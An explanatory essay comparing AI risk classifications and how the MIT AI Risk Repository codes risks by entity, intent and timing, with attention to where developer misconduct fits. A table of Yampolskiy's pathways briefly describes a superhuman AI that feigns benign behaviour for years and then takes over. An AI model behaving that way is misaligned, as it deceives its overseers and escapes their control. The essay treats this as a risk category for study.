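# Classifying AI risks by actor, intent and accountability, and where developer conduct fits

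## Why is it hard to say what kind of AI risk a developer's conduct is?

AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence will harm people. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), a database run from MIT, had gathered 65 lists of the kinds of AI risk by March 2025. A typical list has a heading for misuse, where people use AI to do damage, another for malfunction, where systems go wrong, and perhaps one for harm that comes from competition or from the spread of the technology. The conduct of the company that built the system is harder to place. The company chooses the training data, decides how long to test and picks the release date. When it does these things badly and people get hurt, the result somewhat resembles both misuse and malfunction but doesn't quite fit either.

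Writers on AI often use "harm," "hazard" and "risk" loosely. A harm is damage that someone suffers. A hazard is a thing or situation that can cause harm. A risk is the prospect of harm, usually weighed by how likely it is and how bad it would be. For example, a program that can write working break-in software is a hazard. If a hospital loses its patient records to that software, the loss is a harm. The risk is what a careful person would have estimated beforehand. Lists of AI risks often mix these with causes. Slattery and colleagues found that some of the lists they collected sort risks by cause ("Humans create dangerous AI by mistake") and others by hazard or harm ("Noisy Training Data"). They could not merge the two kinds of list, so they built two classifications. A developer's conduct is a cause that can lead to almost any harm, from a privacy leak to a mass poisoning, so it has no single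 place in a list of harms.

Developer conduct is what the organisation that builds an AI system does or does not do in designing, testing, releasing, monitoring and reporting on it. Misconduct is the part of this conduct that falls below a duty or a standard of care, whether the developer was careless, knew what it was doing or was malicious. Misuse is harm that a person deliberately causes by using an AI system. For example, a fraudster who clones a voice to trick a bank misuses the software, and the firm that sold it may have done nothing wrong. A misaligned AI system pursues aims that conflict with those of the people it should serve, so the fault lies in the system, although somebody trained it.

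### One release, four companies

Imagine that a company releases a model (the trained program at the core of an AI system) and the model harms many people. Say it gives dangerous medical advice to people who ask in good faith, so that no user has done anything wrong. From the outside the event is always the same. Only the company differs:

- In variant (a) the company tested the model carefully and could not have foreseen the harm.
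- In variant (b) it carelessly skipped a test that would have caught the problem.
- In variant (c) it knew that the harm was likely and released the model anyway, out of indifference.
- In variant (d) it built the model to do the harm.

Most people would judge these four companies very differently. A classification does not have to sort risks by blame, and there can be good reasons not to, but it should at least have a category that fits each company.

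### Four lists of fixed categories

A fixed category is a heading in a list where each risk goes entirely under one heading. In 2019 the prevailing list had two headings, misuse and accident. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that these two missed a great deal. By misuse they meant people using AI unethically, most clearly when the motive is malicious. By accidents they meant harms from systems that behave in unintended ways, such as a self-driving car that misreads the road. They added a structural perspective to cover harm that arises because a technology changes the conditions under which people compete and decide. Their example was the European railways before the First World War. On one reading of the history, the railways' interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions about mobilisation, even though the trains ran as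 designed and nobody misused them. As a rough test, they suggested looking at the structure if the level of risk would have stayed about the same had one agent behaved differently.

Four years later Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, sorted by source:

- *Malicious use*: people or groups deliberately use AI to cause widespread harm.
- *AI race*: competition pushes companies or countries to deploy unsafe systems, though this serves nobody's interest.
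- *Organizational risks*: accidents that arise from the complexity of AI systems and of the organisations that develop them.
- *Rogue AIs*: people fail to control a technology more intelligent than they are.

They labelled the causes intentional, structural, accidental and internal, in that order.

The two newer lists matter more today. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, set out Google DeepMind's plan for artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning roughly a system as good as highly skilled people at a wide range of non-physical tasks. (Dafoe is one of the authors, and the structural heading has survived from his 2019 essay.) The definitions are precise enough to be worth giving closely:

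- *Misuse*: a user intentionally uses the system to cause harm, against the developer's intent.
- *Misalignment*: the AI system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent.
- *Mistakes*: the system produces a short run of outputs that directly cause harm, without knowing that they would lead to consequences the developer did not intend.
- *Structural risks*: harms from the interaction of many people, organisations or systems, which nobody could have prevented simply by changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls.

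"Knowingly" here covers anything in the model or its training that one could in principle have used to predict the harm, including biases the model cannot put into words.

The other recent list is in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment with an advisory panel of nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. The list has three headings. Misuse is when actors deliberately use AI systems to cause harm. Malfunctions are when systems fail or behave in unexpected and harmful ways. Systemic risks, such as effects on jobs and human autonomy, arise from widespread deployment across society and the economy.

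None of these works discusses the four companies, so the filing below applies the definitions to them.

| List | (a) careful | (b) careless | (c) aware and indifferent | (d) malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Accident | Accident, perhaps with structural causes | Accident with structural causes, or misuse | Misuse |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Organizational risks, or rogue AIs | Organizational risks, or AI race | Organizational risks, or AI race | Malicious use |
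| Shah and colleagues | Mistake or misalignment | Mistake or misalignment | The same, or no heading | No heading |
| Bengio and colleagues | Malfunction | Malfunction | Malfunction, with some strain | Misuse, if releasing counts as using |

### Where the filing goes wrong

Variant (d), in which a company sets out to hurt people and succeeds, fits three of the lists but not Google DeepMind's. It fits the 2026 definition only if building and releasing a model counts as using it. In the Google DeepMind list, misuse requires a user who acts against the developer's intent, and there is no such user here. Misalignment and mistakes both require a harm that the developer did not intend, but this developer intended it. Structural risks, in the paper's fuller definition, are harms that no human or AI intends. The list would therefore classify a rogue employee who used the model to harm the public under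 misuse, but it has no category for a company that did the same thing as a matter of policy.

This is less of a mistake than it sounds, because Shah and colleagues drew their areas to group risks that call for similar countermeasures, and they write that the areas are "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive". A developer can counter a misbehaving user with access controls and monitoring, and a misbehaving model with better training and oversight. A company planning its own defences can reasonably assume that its own intentions are good, but a regulator overseeing that company can't.

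The classification of variant (c) depends on whether foreseen harm counts as intended. The company foresaw the harm but did not want it, or at least did not release the model to cause it. Under the Google DeepMind definitions, the company belongs in the same category as the careful one if foreseen harm does not count as intended, and in no category, like the malicious one, if it does. The 2026 definition has a similar but smaller problem. It defines a malfunction as a failure, or as behaviour that is unexpected and harmful. The patients did not expect the bad advice, but the company did because its own staff had warned it, so it is not obvious that the model malfunctioned. Misuse does not fit well either, since the company was trying to sell a product and the injuries were a side effect.

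Knowing conduct can easily be mistaken for a technical fault. When one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a person in early 2018, commentators at first blamed brittle computer vision. As Zwetsloot and Dafoe recount it, later investigations showed that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had deliberately switched the brake off. They feared that an over-sensitive brake would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit. The crash could therefore be classed as an accident, a structural harm or misconduct. Zwetsloot and Dafoe use it to argue for a structural view of risk, and the pressures they describe were surely real. But people inside the company decided to disable the brake, and the crash would probably not have happened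 if they had decided otherwise. That counts against calling it purely structural, by the essay's own rough test.

Hendrycks and colleagues discuss corporate carelessness at more length than the others, but they spread the discussion across several chapters. Their chapter on the AI race covers the Ford Pinto, a car with a fuel tank that could explode in rear collisions, which Ford planned to design and manufacture in 25 months. It also covers the Boeing airliner whose inadequate testing and pilot training led to two crashes and 346 deaths. The chapter on organizational risks covers the space shuttle Challenger, which NASA launched despite evidence of potentially fatal flaws. These cases are separated by whether the organisation was under pressure from a rival, not by how much it knew or how careful it was. Hendrycks and colleagues also warn about recklessness in the chapter on malicious use,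 with the example of a well-meaning research team that publishes a biology model that others could use to make weapons.

The same paper includes an invented story, "Weak Safety Culture", that is very close to variant (c). A company's chief risk officer warns that the next model could help attackers break into critical systems. The other executives reply that competitors have done much less, and the officer reluctantly signs off. After the release, a hacker uses the model to get far into a bank's network, and the company fixes only that vulnerability. Before the next, larger model, the officer asks for a delay, is overruled again and resigns, bound by a non-disparagement agreement not to criticize the company. Terrorists then use the new model to steal nuclear and biological secrets. The story appears under organizational risks, which the paper labels "accidental". Yet the terrorists acted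 on purpose, the executives had their rivals in mind, and the company had been warned twice, so the story could appear unchanged in any of three chapters.

Variant (b), the skipped test, is hard to classify because people disagree about what "accident" means. In the comments on a LessWrong post, *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival), one participant places negligent but unintended harm between accident and misuse. Rohin Shah, later the first author of the Google DeepMind paper, replies that when a company deploys a product, "accident" already sounds like an accusation, since people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and blame Boeing for them. He grants that outside the context of products, the word suggests nobody is to blame. Both readings are ordinary English. On Shah's reading, harm caused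 by a careless company counts as an accident, but so does harm caused by a careful one, so a reader who sees only the word "accident" can't tell whether the company was careless.

Every classification has a category for the careful company of variant (a), though sometimes an unflattering one. The company falls under organizational risks even if it did nothing wrong, because Hendrycks and colleagues, following the sociologist Charles Perrow, hold that some accidents are unavoidable in complex systems. Under the Google DeepMind definitions, whether the bad medical advice is a mistake or misalignment depends on the inside of the model. It is misalignment if training rewarded confident answers over correct ones, and a mistake if the model would normally have been right but nobody had told it about the patient's allergy. These definitions don't consider how careful the company was, so (a) and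 (b) get the same label in each case.

This fits Zwetsloot and Dafoe's complaint that the older categories of misuse and accident tend to identify only the last step in the causal chain, either the person who used the technology or the system that behaved oddly. A developer usually acts several steps earlier. In the two recent works, developer conduct appears mainly among the remedies, and neither work has a separate risk category for a company's failure to carry them out. Shah and colleagues recommend testing and staged release to guard against mistakes. Bengio and colleagues have a separate chapter on risk management and count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025.

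### Filing and describing

Adding a heading for developer misconduct might repair the lists, depending on what the headings are for. A list of categories is exclusive if no risk fits two headings, and exhaustive if every risk fits at least one. If a list is both, each risk fits exactly one heading, so one can count risks without counting any twice. Neither of the two recent lists is presented as exclusive or exhaustive. A misconduct heading would cover variant (d) in the Google DeepMind list, bringing that list closer to exhaustive. But it would also overlap with nearly every other heading, because the company that skipped a test would fit under both misconduct and mistakes. Structural risk already has this problem. The forum post *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* notes that structural risks can overlap with misuse and accidents, and that reserving the heading for cases where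 structural causes are especially important would leave its boundary vague.

It is easy to make a classification cover every case. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), which classifies large-scale AI harms by who is accountable, borrows a method from safety engineering called fault tree analysis. The engineer puts the event to avoid at the root and tests a condition at each branching. As long as the branches at every point cover all the possibilities, the endpoints cover every case. But Critch and Russell warn that this doesn't guarantee the classification is useful. Their example is sorting harms by whether the day of the month is a prime number, which would place every harm under one of two headings without helping anyone understand them.

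Librarians faced the filing problem long before anyone worried about AI. A book can stand in only one place on a shelf, so older schemes gave each book one position in a long list of subjects, and a book on treating lung disease in India had to go under medicine or under India. In 1933 S. R. Ranganathan, an Indian mathematician who became a librarian, published a scheme in which the librarian asks the same few questions about every book: what thing it deals with, what that thing is made of, what process or activity is involved, where, and when. The answers are called facets, and the librarian joins them to form the book's classification mark. Nobody has to create a heading for "lungs, treatment, India, 1950s" in advance.

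Risks can be treated the same way. A dimension is a question asked about every risk, and its levels are the permitted answers. In principle, the answer to each question is independent of the answers to the others. The Causal Taxonomy, one of the two classifications in the MIT repository, has three dimensions (who caused the risk, whether intentionally, and when) with three levels each. Its nine labels give 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible descriptions, or cells. A fixed list would need 27 headings to draw the same distinctions. One level on each dimension is "Other", for risks that are unclear or fit neither main answer, which keeps the scheme exhaustive. Only 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 cells have a definite answer to all three questions, and the remaining 19 contain at least one "Other".

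Three yes-or-no questions distinguish the four companies: whether the company took proper care, whether it knew that the harm was likely, and whether it aimed at the harm. The answers are yes, no, no for the careful company; no, no, no for the careless one; no, yes, no for the indifferent one; and no, yes, yes for the malicious one. Three questions allow eight combinations, so four are left over, and at least one of those is worth including. A company with the answers yes, yes, no tested properly, found a likely harm, judged in good faith that the benefits were larger, and released the model with a warning, as makers of medicines routinely do. A grid would show this missing case as an empty cell, which a list of headings cannot do.

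The method is only useful if somebody chooses good questions. The levels within each dimension must still be exclusive and exhaustive, so people who disagree about whether foreseen harm is intended harm will also disagree about which level to tick. And however well an office has described a case, it may still have to choose whether to send it to its fraud team or its product-safety team.

The question is contentious because researchers disagree about whether governing developers is part of AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the aims they should. Shah and colleagues treat governance as separate. They restrict misalignment to cases where a system knowingly goes against its developer's intent, though they acknowledge in a footnote that other writers define alignment much more broadly. They call technical work "only half of the picture", with governance as the complement.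 Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse*, also keep the two apart. They argue that an AGI aligned with human goals would still carry a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse by humans, that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase this risk, and that good governance therefore seems essential as well. One objection to separating them is that the malicious company's model does exactly what its maker wants, so a definition that counts it as aligned leaves out the people it hurts. The answer depends largely on whether an AI system is supposed to serve its developer or everybody.

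## How does the MIT AI Risk Repository classify a risk by entity, intent and timing?

The three questions in the Causal Taxonomy (who caused the risk, whether they meant to, and when) come from an older scheme by Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville. *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (Yampolskiy, 2015) lists the ways an AI system could become dangerous. Yampolskiy thought the usual film plot, in which a machine becomes self-aware and rebels, was probably the least likely of these, so most of his list covers other pathways.

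### Eight pathways

Yampolskiy classified the ways a system can become dangerous by timing, either before or after deployment, and by cause. He called three of the causes external. A person might make the system dangerous on purpose or by mistake, or something in its surroundings might do it. The fourth cause is internal, meaning that the system modifies itself. Two timings and four causes give eight pathways, which he lettered a to h.

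| Cause | Before deployment | After deployment |
|---|---|---|
| On purpose | (a) An army builds a killer robot, or a saboteur with access to the code makes it unsafe | (b) A hacker flips a sign, and a system meant to cure cancer tries to maximise cancer cases |
| By mistake | (c) A designer writes a bug, or gives the system goals that disregard human safety | (d) The system misunderstands a command, or a user gives it a badly thought-out one |
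| Environment | (e) Astronomers extract a complete AI from an alien signal | (f) A cosmic ray flips the one bit that keeps the system friendly |
| Independently | (g) A self-improving system becomes independent and pursues its own goals | (h) A superhuman system pretends to be benign for years and then takes over |

Yampolskiy's main argument is that deliberate, malevolent design is the most important problem in AI safety, because someone who builds an AI to do harm can also give it every other kind of fault. He added that very little can be done about this until the law makes building such a system a crime. Pathway a covers the malicious company from the four invented cases, which had no heading in Google DeepMind's list.

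The indifferent company is harder to place because it fits both "on purpose," which Yampolskiy described as deliberate action, and "by mistake," which he described as a side effect of poor design. It released its model deliberately, and the injuries were a side effect of a design it knew was poor.

His "cause" mixes two questions, whether someone intended the problem and who or what caused it. "On purpose" and "by mistake" describe only intent, so pathway a includes both a developer who plants a fault before release and a saboteur who breaks in and does the same. "Environment" and "independently" describe only the source. Pathway h therefore includes both the machine that fakes good behaviour for years and IBM's Watson, which picked up swearing from bad data, although the two went wrong in different ways.

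Yampolskiy acknowledged that dangerous properties can enter a system both before and after deployment. He also wrote that most of the problems he listed would fit several categories, so he put each where he thought it most likely to occur. Bugs appear under both c and d because a bug written before release may stay hidden until long afterwards. He called the line between before and after deployment "very blurry" for systems that improve themselves, and suggested drawing it at the point where the system becomes more capable than people.

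### The entries that needed classifying

Slattery and colleagues needed to classify a large collection of risks that other people had already described in their own words, whereas Yampolskiy classified dangerous systems that he had thought up or read about.

The team built the collection by searching for documents that propose a general classification of AI risks. They excluded documents about a single kind of risk, industry or place. The search in April 2024 and the follow-up of references produced 17,288 records. The team screened 7,945 of them, using software that learned from their choices to predict when further screening would find little, then read 91 documents in full and kept 43. They copied the risk categories and subcategories from each document into the database as separate entries. Each entry is linked to its source, with quotations and page numbers, so readers can check it.

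The first version, from August 2024, had 777 risks from those 43 documents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which runs the repository, reports in its *Repository Update* (2025) that it added 13 documents in December 2024, 9 in April 2025 and 9 in December 2025, for a total of 74. Slattery and colleagues count 1,725 risks in the 74 documents in the journal version of their paper (*Patterns*, March 2026). That count is safer to use than the total of about 1,870 reached by adding up the rounded figures in the group's announcements. In late August 2026, the group's index of its own pages still listed the December 2025 version as the latest. A newer addition, MIT FutureTech's *MIT AI Risk Navigator*, is a tool that connects the same risks to the group's collections of incidents, laws and countermeasures.

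An entry in the repository can be as broad as "Privacy risks" or as narrow as one way of leaking data, and a danger described in ten documents is entered ten times. The total of 1,725 entries is therefore not evidence of 1,725 separate dangers.

### Three rounds of revision

The team classified this material using a method called best-fit framework synthesis. In this method, researchers pick the published scheme that seems closest to what they need and try to code a sample of their material with it, which means assigning each entry to categories. They look for common themes in whatever doesn't fit, change the scheme to make room for it, and then code another sample. They stop when the categories no longer need to change.

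Slattery and colleagues chose Yampolskiy's scheme because it was simple, comprehensive, well enough defined and much cited, with 116 citations at the time. Starting from an existing scheme is faster than inventing categories from 1,725 entries, but they acknowledge that the old scheme shapes how they see everything else. Yampolskiy wanted to know how a *system* became dangerous. Growing inequality involves no particular system going wrong, but it still has to be classified using questions designed for risks such as killer robots and cosmic rays.

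Before coding started, the team split Yampolskiy's "cause" into two variables. Cause recorded whether the risk came from inside or outside the AI system, and Intent recorded whether it was intentional, unintentional or environmental. These variables and Timing also had levels for "both" and "unclear", which gave 4 × 5 × 4 = 80 possible combinations. Yampolskiy's eight pathways used only eight of them, and none combined an internal cause with intention. The team translated both of his "independently" pathways as internal and unintentional, although a machine that fakes good behaviour until it can seize power is acting intentionally. The new variables did make it possible to classify such a risk as internal and intentional.

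Three of the authors then coded a set of risks and found that "cause" was still too broad, because it could cover almost anything about a risk, including its intent and timing. They had mostly been recording the main actor in each description, so they replaced Cause with Actor and made its main levels AI and human. They moved "environmental" from Intent to Actor because they had used it only to mean that nobody acted. They also separated risks with an unclear actor from those with an actor that is neither human nor AI, such as the aliens mentioned in one document. They renamed "unclear" as "ambiguous" because a coder working quickly could confuse "unclear" with "unintentional".

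In the second round, two authors coded more risks and decided that the scheme had too many levels, because most clearly described risks involved either an AI or a human and happened either before or after deployment. They reduced every variable to two main levels and a third called "Other".

The third round was a review by four experts and likely users. One suggested recording how severe and how probable each risk is, which the team left for later. Another objected that the word "Actor" treats AI tools as though they were AI agents, when a tool is no more an actor than a gun that someone uses to kill, so the team changed the word to "Entity". Two coders also complained that the definitions of intention were underspecified. The early draft had defined an intentional risk as one that occurs through intentional action, and the team replaced this with less circular definitions.

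The rename is the least convincing of these changes because the AI level still requires "a decision or action made by an AI system". The expert had asked whether a program that somebody else built and started has made a decision, and a coder classifying a badly trained loan-scoring program still has to answer that question under the new name.

### The nine levels

In the final version a coder must choose exactly one level on each dimension. The table follows the journal version's definitions closely.

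| Dimension | Level | A risk belongs here if |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | Human | a decision or action made by humans causes it |
| Entity | AI | a decision or action made by an AI system causes it |
| Entity | Other | people and an AI system bring it about together, or its source does not make clear which entity causes it |
| Intent | Intentional | it occurs due to an expected outcome from pursuing a goal |
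| Intent | Unintentional | it occurs due to an unexpected outcome from pursuing a goal |
| Intent | Other | its source presents it without clearly specifying the intentionality |
| Timing | Pre-deployment | it occurs before the AI is deployed |
| Timing | Post-deployment | it occurs after the AI model has been trained and deployed |
| Timing | Other | it occurs across both phases, or its source gives no clear time of occurrence |

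The definitions of Other have changed. In the April 2025 edition of the paper, the Other level of Entity covered risks with "some other reason" or an ambiguous cause, with no mention of interaction between people and AI. The repository's website, MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, still had this shorter wording in June 2026. Someone using the website to classify a new risk caused by both people and AI could therefore put it under Human or AI, although it belongs under Other by the journal's definition.

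The definition of "intentional" covers any harm that was expected, even if nobody wanted it, though many people would use the word more narrowly. Read literally, it makes the indifferent company's harm intentional, because the company expected people to get hurt while it pursued its goal of selling a product.

Coders follow three rules when applying these levels. The most important is to code each risk as the source document presents it, without adding an interpretation or guessing at intentions. The same biased AI could therefore be coded differently depending on a document's wording. In the team's examples, the risk is intentional if a document warns that developers could deliberately design an AI to be biased against some groups, unintentional if the AI becomes biased by accident from incomplete data, and Other if the document warns only that an AI may have an unfair bias.

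This rule is sensible for a review of what other people have written. If coders filled in missing intentions, they would be recording their own theories of AI risk, and nobody could later separate those from what the documents contained. But the rule also makes the codes evidence of how authors describe risks, and only indirect evidence of what causes them. Slattery and colleagues say much the same when they call the taxonomy a descriptive framework for how existing taxonomies attribute risk.

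Coders also assign Other when a risk fits two levels of the same dimension. For example, if a document describes a danger that could arise both before and after release, they code its timing as Other, even if one time is likelier.

The remaining rule defines deployment, which Yampolskiy had left undefined. The team counts a product as deployed when end users, and not only its developers, are using it. By this definition, a model that only a company's own engineers have used has not been deployed, even if they have used it for months and it could cause harm. This makes it easier to tell whether a risk arises before or after deployment, though the team concedes that companies now release, monitor, retrain and update their models in cycles, so a system may be in use and under development at once.

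The definitions are less clear about which event a coder should date. If an engineer makes an error in March, the company releases the product in June, and somebody gets hurt in September, "the risk occurs" could refer to any of these events. Slattery and colleagues illustrate Pre-deployment with weaknesses that coding errors leave in a model. That dates the risk by the error, since an attacker would normally exploit the weakness later. But they count biased or false outputs from a finished system mostly as Post-deployment, although the fault usually entered during training. The definitions allow either choice. The choice matters a good deal for a company that skips a safety test, because the omission happens before release and the injuries happen after it.

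### Two entries worked through

In 2022 Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind published a list of risks from language models, and the MIT team copied its categories into the database. One category, misinformation, covers cases where a language model produces false, misleading or poor-quality information and the user has no malicious intent.

In the description, the model is what acts, so the Entity level is AI. The Intent level is Unintentional because the user isn't malicious, nobody else mentioned is aiming at falsehood, and the false information is an unexpected result of trying to get a useful answer. The description gives no date, so Timing must be inferred. It mentions a user, and a product with end users has been deployed, so the level is Post-deployment. The full classification is AI, Unintentional, Post-deployment, which was the second most common combination in the April 2025 edition.

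Slattery and colleagues explain Yampolskiy's pathway b with a contrasting example, in which a person uses a language model to generate fake news for political gain. This risk is Human, Intentional and Post-deployment, the most common combination, because a person creates the falsehood deliberately with a model already in use. The two false articles might be identical, but the taxonomy classifies them differently because only in this case did somebody want the article to be false.

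The first example is slightly inconsistent, though, because the Entity was the model but the evidence about intention concerned the user. Slattery and colleagues describe Intent as being about "an entity pursuing a goal", so when the entity is an AI, one might expect the goal to be the AI's. The entry contains nothing about what the model expected, if it expected anything, or about the developer, who may have known that the model made things up. Coders who keep to the entry's wording have to leave that possibility out.

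A less definite entry is about AI systems that might infringe people's privacy, whether by gathering personal data, by handling it or by inferring things from it. Entity is AI because the AI system does the infringing. The system might collect private data because somebody wanted it to, or infer a user's illness without anybody having planned that. The entry covers both possibilities, and Slattery and colleagues give it as an example of Intent coded Other. Timing also seems to be Other under the definitions, because the entry doesn't state a time and a system can gather data both for training and during use.

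One entry is about the electricity, cooling water and rare metals that generative models need. The coders classed its Timing as Other because both training and running a model use these resources. Another is about external tools such as web services, which "present trustworthiness and privacy issues" to applications built on language models. The coders classed its Intent as Other because they could not tell whether anybody intends these issues.

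"Other" can mean that a risk belongs to both main levels, that it belongs to neither, or that the source describes it unclearly. The earlier drafts separated at least some of these cases, but the second round of revision merged them. The simpler scheme is easier to use, and a reviewer counting what the literature covers may not need the distinctions. However, it makes risks to which a person and an AI system both contribute harder to find, because a search for "Other" under Entity also returns every entry that doesn't specify who or what caused the risk.

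The team coded 1,480 of the 1,725 risks. Of the rest, 136 had too little information to assess and 87 did not fit the team's definition of risk, such as an entry reading "Governance - Regulation" that did not explain how regulation was a danger. It is not obvious when an entry has too little information and when it should be coded Other, since Other is meant for details the source left unspecified. In the April 2025 edition, about 7% of the risks were coded Other on all three dimensions, which seems to give little more information than leaving them uncoded.

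### Why there is a second taxonomy

The three dimensions don't record what kind of harm a risk causes. For example, "Human, Intentional, Post-deployment" describes both a fraudster using a cloned voice and a terrorist using AI to design a virus. Slattery and colleagues found that broad schemes of causes were too unspecific to be useful alone and often had no place for the narrow hazards described in other documents. The repository's other classification, the Domain Taxonomy, covers these hazards in seven domains, such as misinformation or privacy and security, which are divided into 24 subdomains.

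The team built the domain taxonomy the same way, starting from Weidinger's list of six areas, which was designed for language models. When they tried it on 100 risks, the risks that most often didn't fit concerned the safety and failures of AI systems themselves, so the team added a seventh domain for these. They also added subcategories for security weaknesses, competition between developers and governance failures. After a trial on another 100 risks, they reworded some labels that had applied only to language models and added a subcategory for the welfare and rights of AI systems.

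The two taxonomies treat borderline cases differently. In the Causal Taxonomy, a risk that falls between two levels is coded as "Other", so readers can see that its classification was unresolved. The Domain Taxonomy has acknowledged overlaps between its domains. AI-generated disinformation, for example, fits under both misinformation and malicious use, but the coder must choose the single most relevant subdomain, so the database doesn't show that the case was borderline.

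The causal and domain taxonomies together can pick out risks that neither would isolate. For example, a model might repeat medical records it memorised from its training data to a stranger, or a blackmailer might use a model to work out private facts about his victims. Both cases can fall under loss of privacy in the domain taxonomy, although the first calls for cleaner training data and the second for catching the blackmailer. In the causal taxonomy, the leaked records fall into the same category as a chatbot's wrong answer about history. The 27 causal combinations and 24 subdomains give 648 possible descriptions, and users can filter the database by any part of them.

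Slattery and colleagues suggest that a company could use the 24 subdomains as a checklist when it reviews a design. They also suggest that a regulator could match remedies to causes, with training requirements for risks from human decisions and technical standards for risks from the actions of AI systems. The checklist seems useful. The advice to regulators is too simple, because a risk is coded as caused by AI if it was described that way in the source document, and a technical standard only works if people at the company follow it.

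## Where does developer conduct appear in the repository, and how reliable is the coding?

Neither of the repository's two taxonomies has a label for developer conduct, so a regulator who wants to know what the collected documents contain about careless or reckless AI companies has to look under labels meant for other purposes. The three causal questions are the obvious place to start, since a company's conduct is a cause.

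### How the risks divide

Slattery and colleagues reported the share of risks at each causal level in both the 2024 and April 2025 editions of their paper. The database grew from 777 entries to 1,612 between the two editions.

| Dimension | Level | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | Human | 34% | 39% |
| Entity | AI | 51% | 41% |
| Entity | Other | 15% | 20% |
| Intent | Intentional | 35% | 34% |
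| Intent | Unintentional | 37% | 35% |
| Intent | Other | 27% | 31% |
| Timing | Pre-deployment | 10% | 13% |
| Timing | Post-deployment | 65% | 62% |
| Timing | Other | 24% | 25% |

In 2024 it looked as though writers on AI risk mostly blamed the machines, with AI causing half of the risks and people only a third. A year later the two were almost level. (The text of the 2025 edition still calls the AI share a majority, though it gives the figure as 40% and the table has 41%.)

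This change could have happened without any change in AI itself, because the team had added 22 documents in the meantime. If the team left its older codes alone, it must have coded only about 30% of the new risks as caused by AI, compared with 51% of the old ones. A document's subject largely determines its codes. For example, all the coded risks from an AI safety benchmark by the non-profit MLCommons, which tests what chatbots write, have the Entity level AI. All those from a 2024 paper by Marchal and colleagues on the misuse of generative AI are coded Human and Intentional. Adding a few more papers like Marchal's would raise the human share again, even if misuse had not increased.

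These percentages are therefore shares of the risks that people have written down, not measures of actual harm. The database doesn't record how likely or severe each risk is, so the risk of human extinction counts the same as the risk of a chatbot being rude. In its data guide for AI assistants, the MIT AI Risk Initiative asks them to keep reported incidents separate from predicted risks, and this advice is useful for human readers too.

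The 2025 shares should still be a fair guide to the current database. The team had coded 1,480 risks by the journal version, 90 more than in April 2025. Even if all 90 were coded as Human, the human share would have risen only from 39% to 43%, assuming the older codes stayed the same.

### All 27 combinations

The April 2025 edition also shows how the three dimensions combine, but omits the exact figure for any combination with less than 2% of the risks.

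| Timing | Entity | Intentional | Unintentional | Intent: Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-deployment | Human | 2% | 4% | under 2% |
| Pre-deployment | AI | under 2% | 2% | under 2% |
| Pre-deployment | Other | under 2% | under 2% | under 2% |
| Post-deployment | Human | 18% | 5% | 3% |
| Post-deployment | AI | 5% | 15% | 9% |
| Post-deployment | Other | 2% | 2% | 4% |
| Other | Human | 3% | 2% | 2% |
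| Other | AI | 3% | 4% | 2% |
| Other | Other | under 2% | 2% | 7% |

Most of the risks attributed to humans are intentional. They account for 23 of the 39 percentage points under Human, compared with only about 8 of the 41 under AI. Two-thirds of the human-caused risks also occur after deployment, when most of the people handling a system are its users. The typical human-caused risk in the database therefore involves someone like a fraudster or a hacker misusing a finished product.

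The combination of Human and Pre-deployment comes closest to developer conduct, because most people who make decisions about a system before its release work for the company building it. About 2% of the risks fall under this combination and are intentional, and another 4% are unintentional, which together makes roughly 80 of the 1,390 entries the team had coded. Slattery and colleagues write that relatively few documents discuss pre-deployment risks from humans, and that this may need attention because of growing concern that bad actors could create dangerous or unethical AI. That concern corresponds to variant (d), the malicious company. If we count only intentional acts before release, variant (d) makes up at most about 2% of the database, or 28 entries, and some of those may concern saboteurs or people who tamper with training data.

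Nearly half of the coded risks are coded Other on at least one of the three variables. Other accounts for 20% of the risks on Entity, 31% on Intent and 25% on Timing, but these are partly different risks, so only between 51% and 53% have a definite answer on all three. A search for developer conduct under Human and Pre-deployment can therefore miss relevant risks. For example, it would miss a warning that companies test their models too little if the document didn't mention when the danger arises. Human-caused risks with no definite timing make up 7%, about as many as the human pre-deployment risks.

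### Developers and users share one level

The larger problem is that the Human level covers all people, whatever their role. Slattery and colleagues give three examples of human actions that place a risk at this level: "choosing poor training data, intentional malicious design, or improper use of AI systems". Developers normally do the first two and users do the third. The taxonomy doesn't divide the level any further, so filtering for Human also returns risks caused by employers who replace staff with software and officials who fail to regulate it.

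Adding Pre-deployment to the filter removes most of the users but not the officials. It also removes anything a developer does wrong after release, such as ignoring complaints, leaving a faulty model on sale or hiding an accident from the authorities. Adding Intentional keeps the malicious company but removes the careless one, and adding Unintentional does the reverse. The indifferent company could be coded either way. No combination of the nine levels returns all the developer conduct in the database, or returns only developer conduct.

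The team suggests adding several variables, including the type of organisation (such as a large technology company or a startup), whether a model is open or closed source, and more than two stages in a system's life. Recording the type of organisation would help a little, because it would at least show that an organisation was involved. But a large company can be the developer of one model and a user of another, so its size doesn't show which role it had.

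### Five places in the Domain Taxonomy

The Domain Taxonomy sorts risks by hazard or harm, and at least five of its 24 subdomains relate to what developers do. The first two columns of figures below give each subdomain's share of all the risks and the share of documents that mention it. The remaining columns describe the risks in that subdomain.

| Subdomain | Risks | Documents | Human | AI | Entity: Other | Pre-deployment |
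|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.1 Power centralisation and unfair distribution of benefits | 4% | 41% | 72% | 4% | 23% | 4% |
| 6.4 Competitive dynamics | 1% | 21% | 68% | 11% | 21% | 21% |
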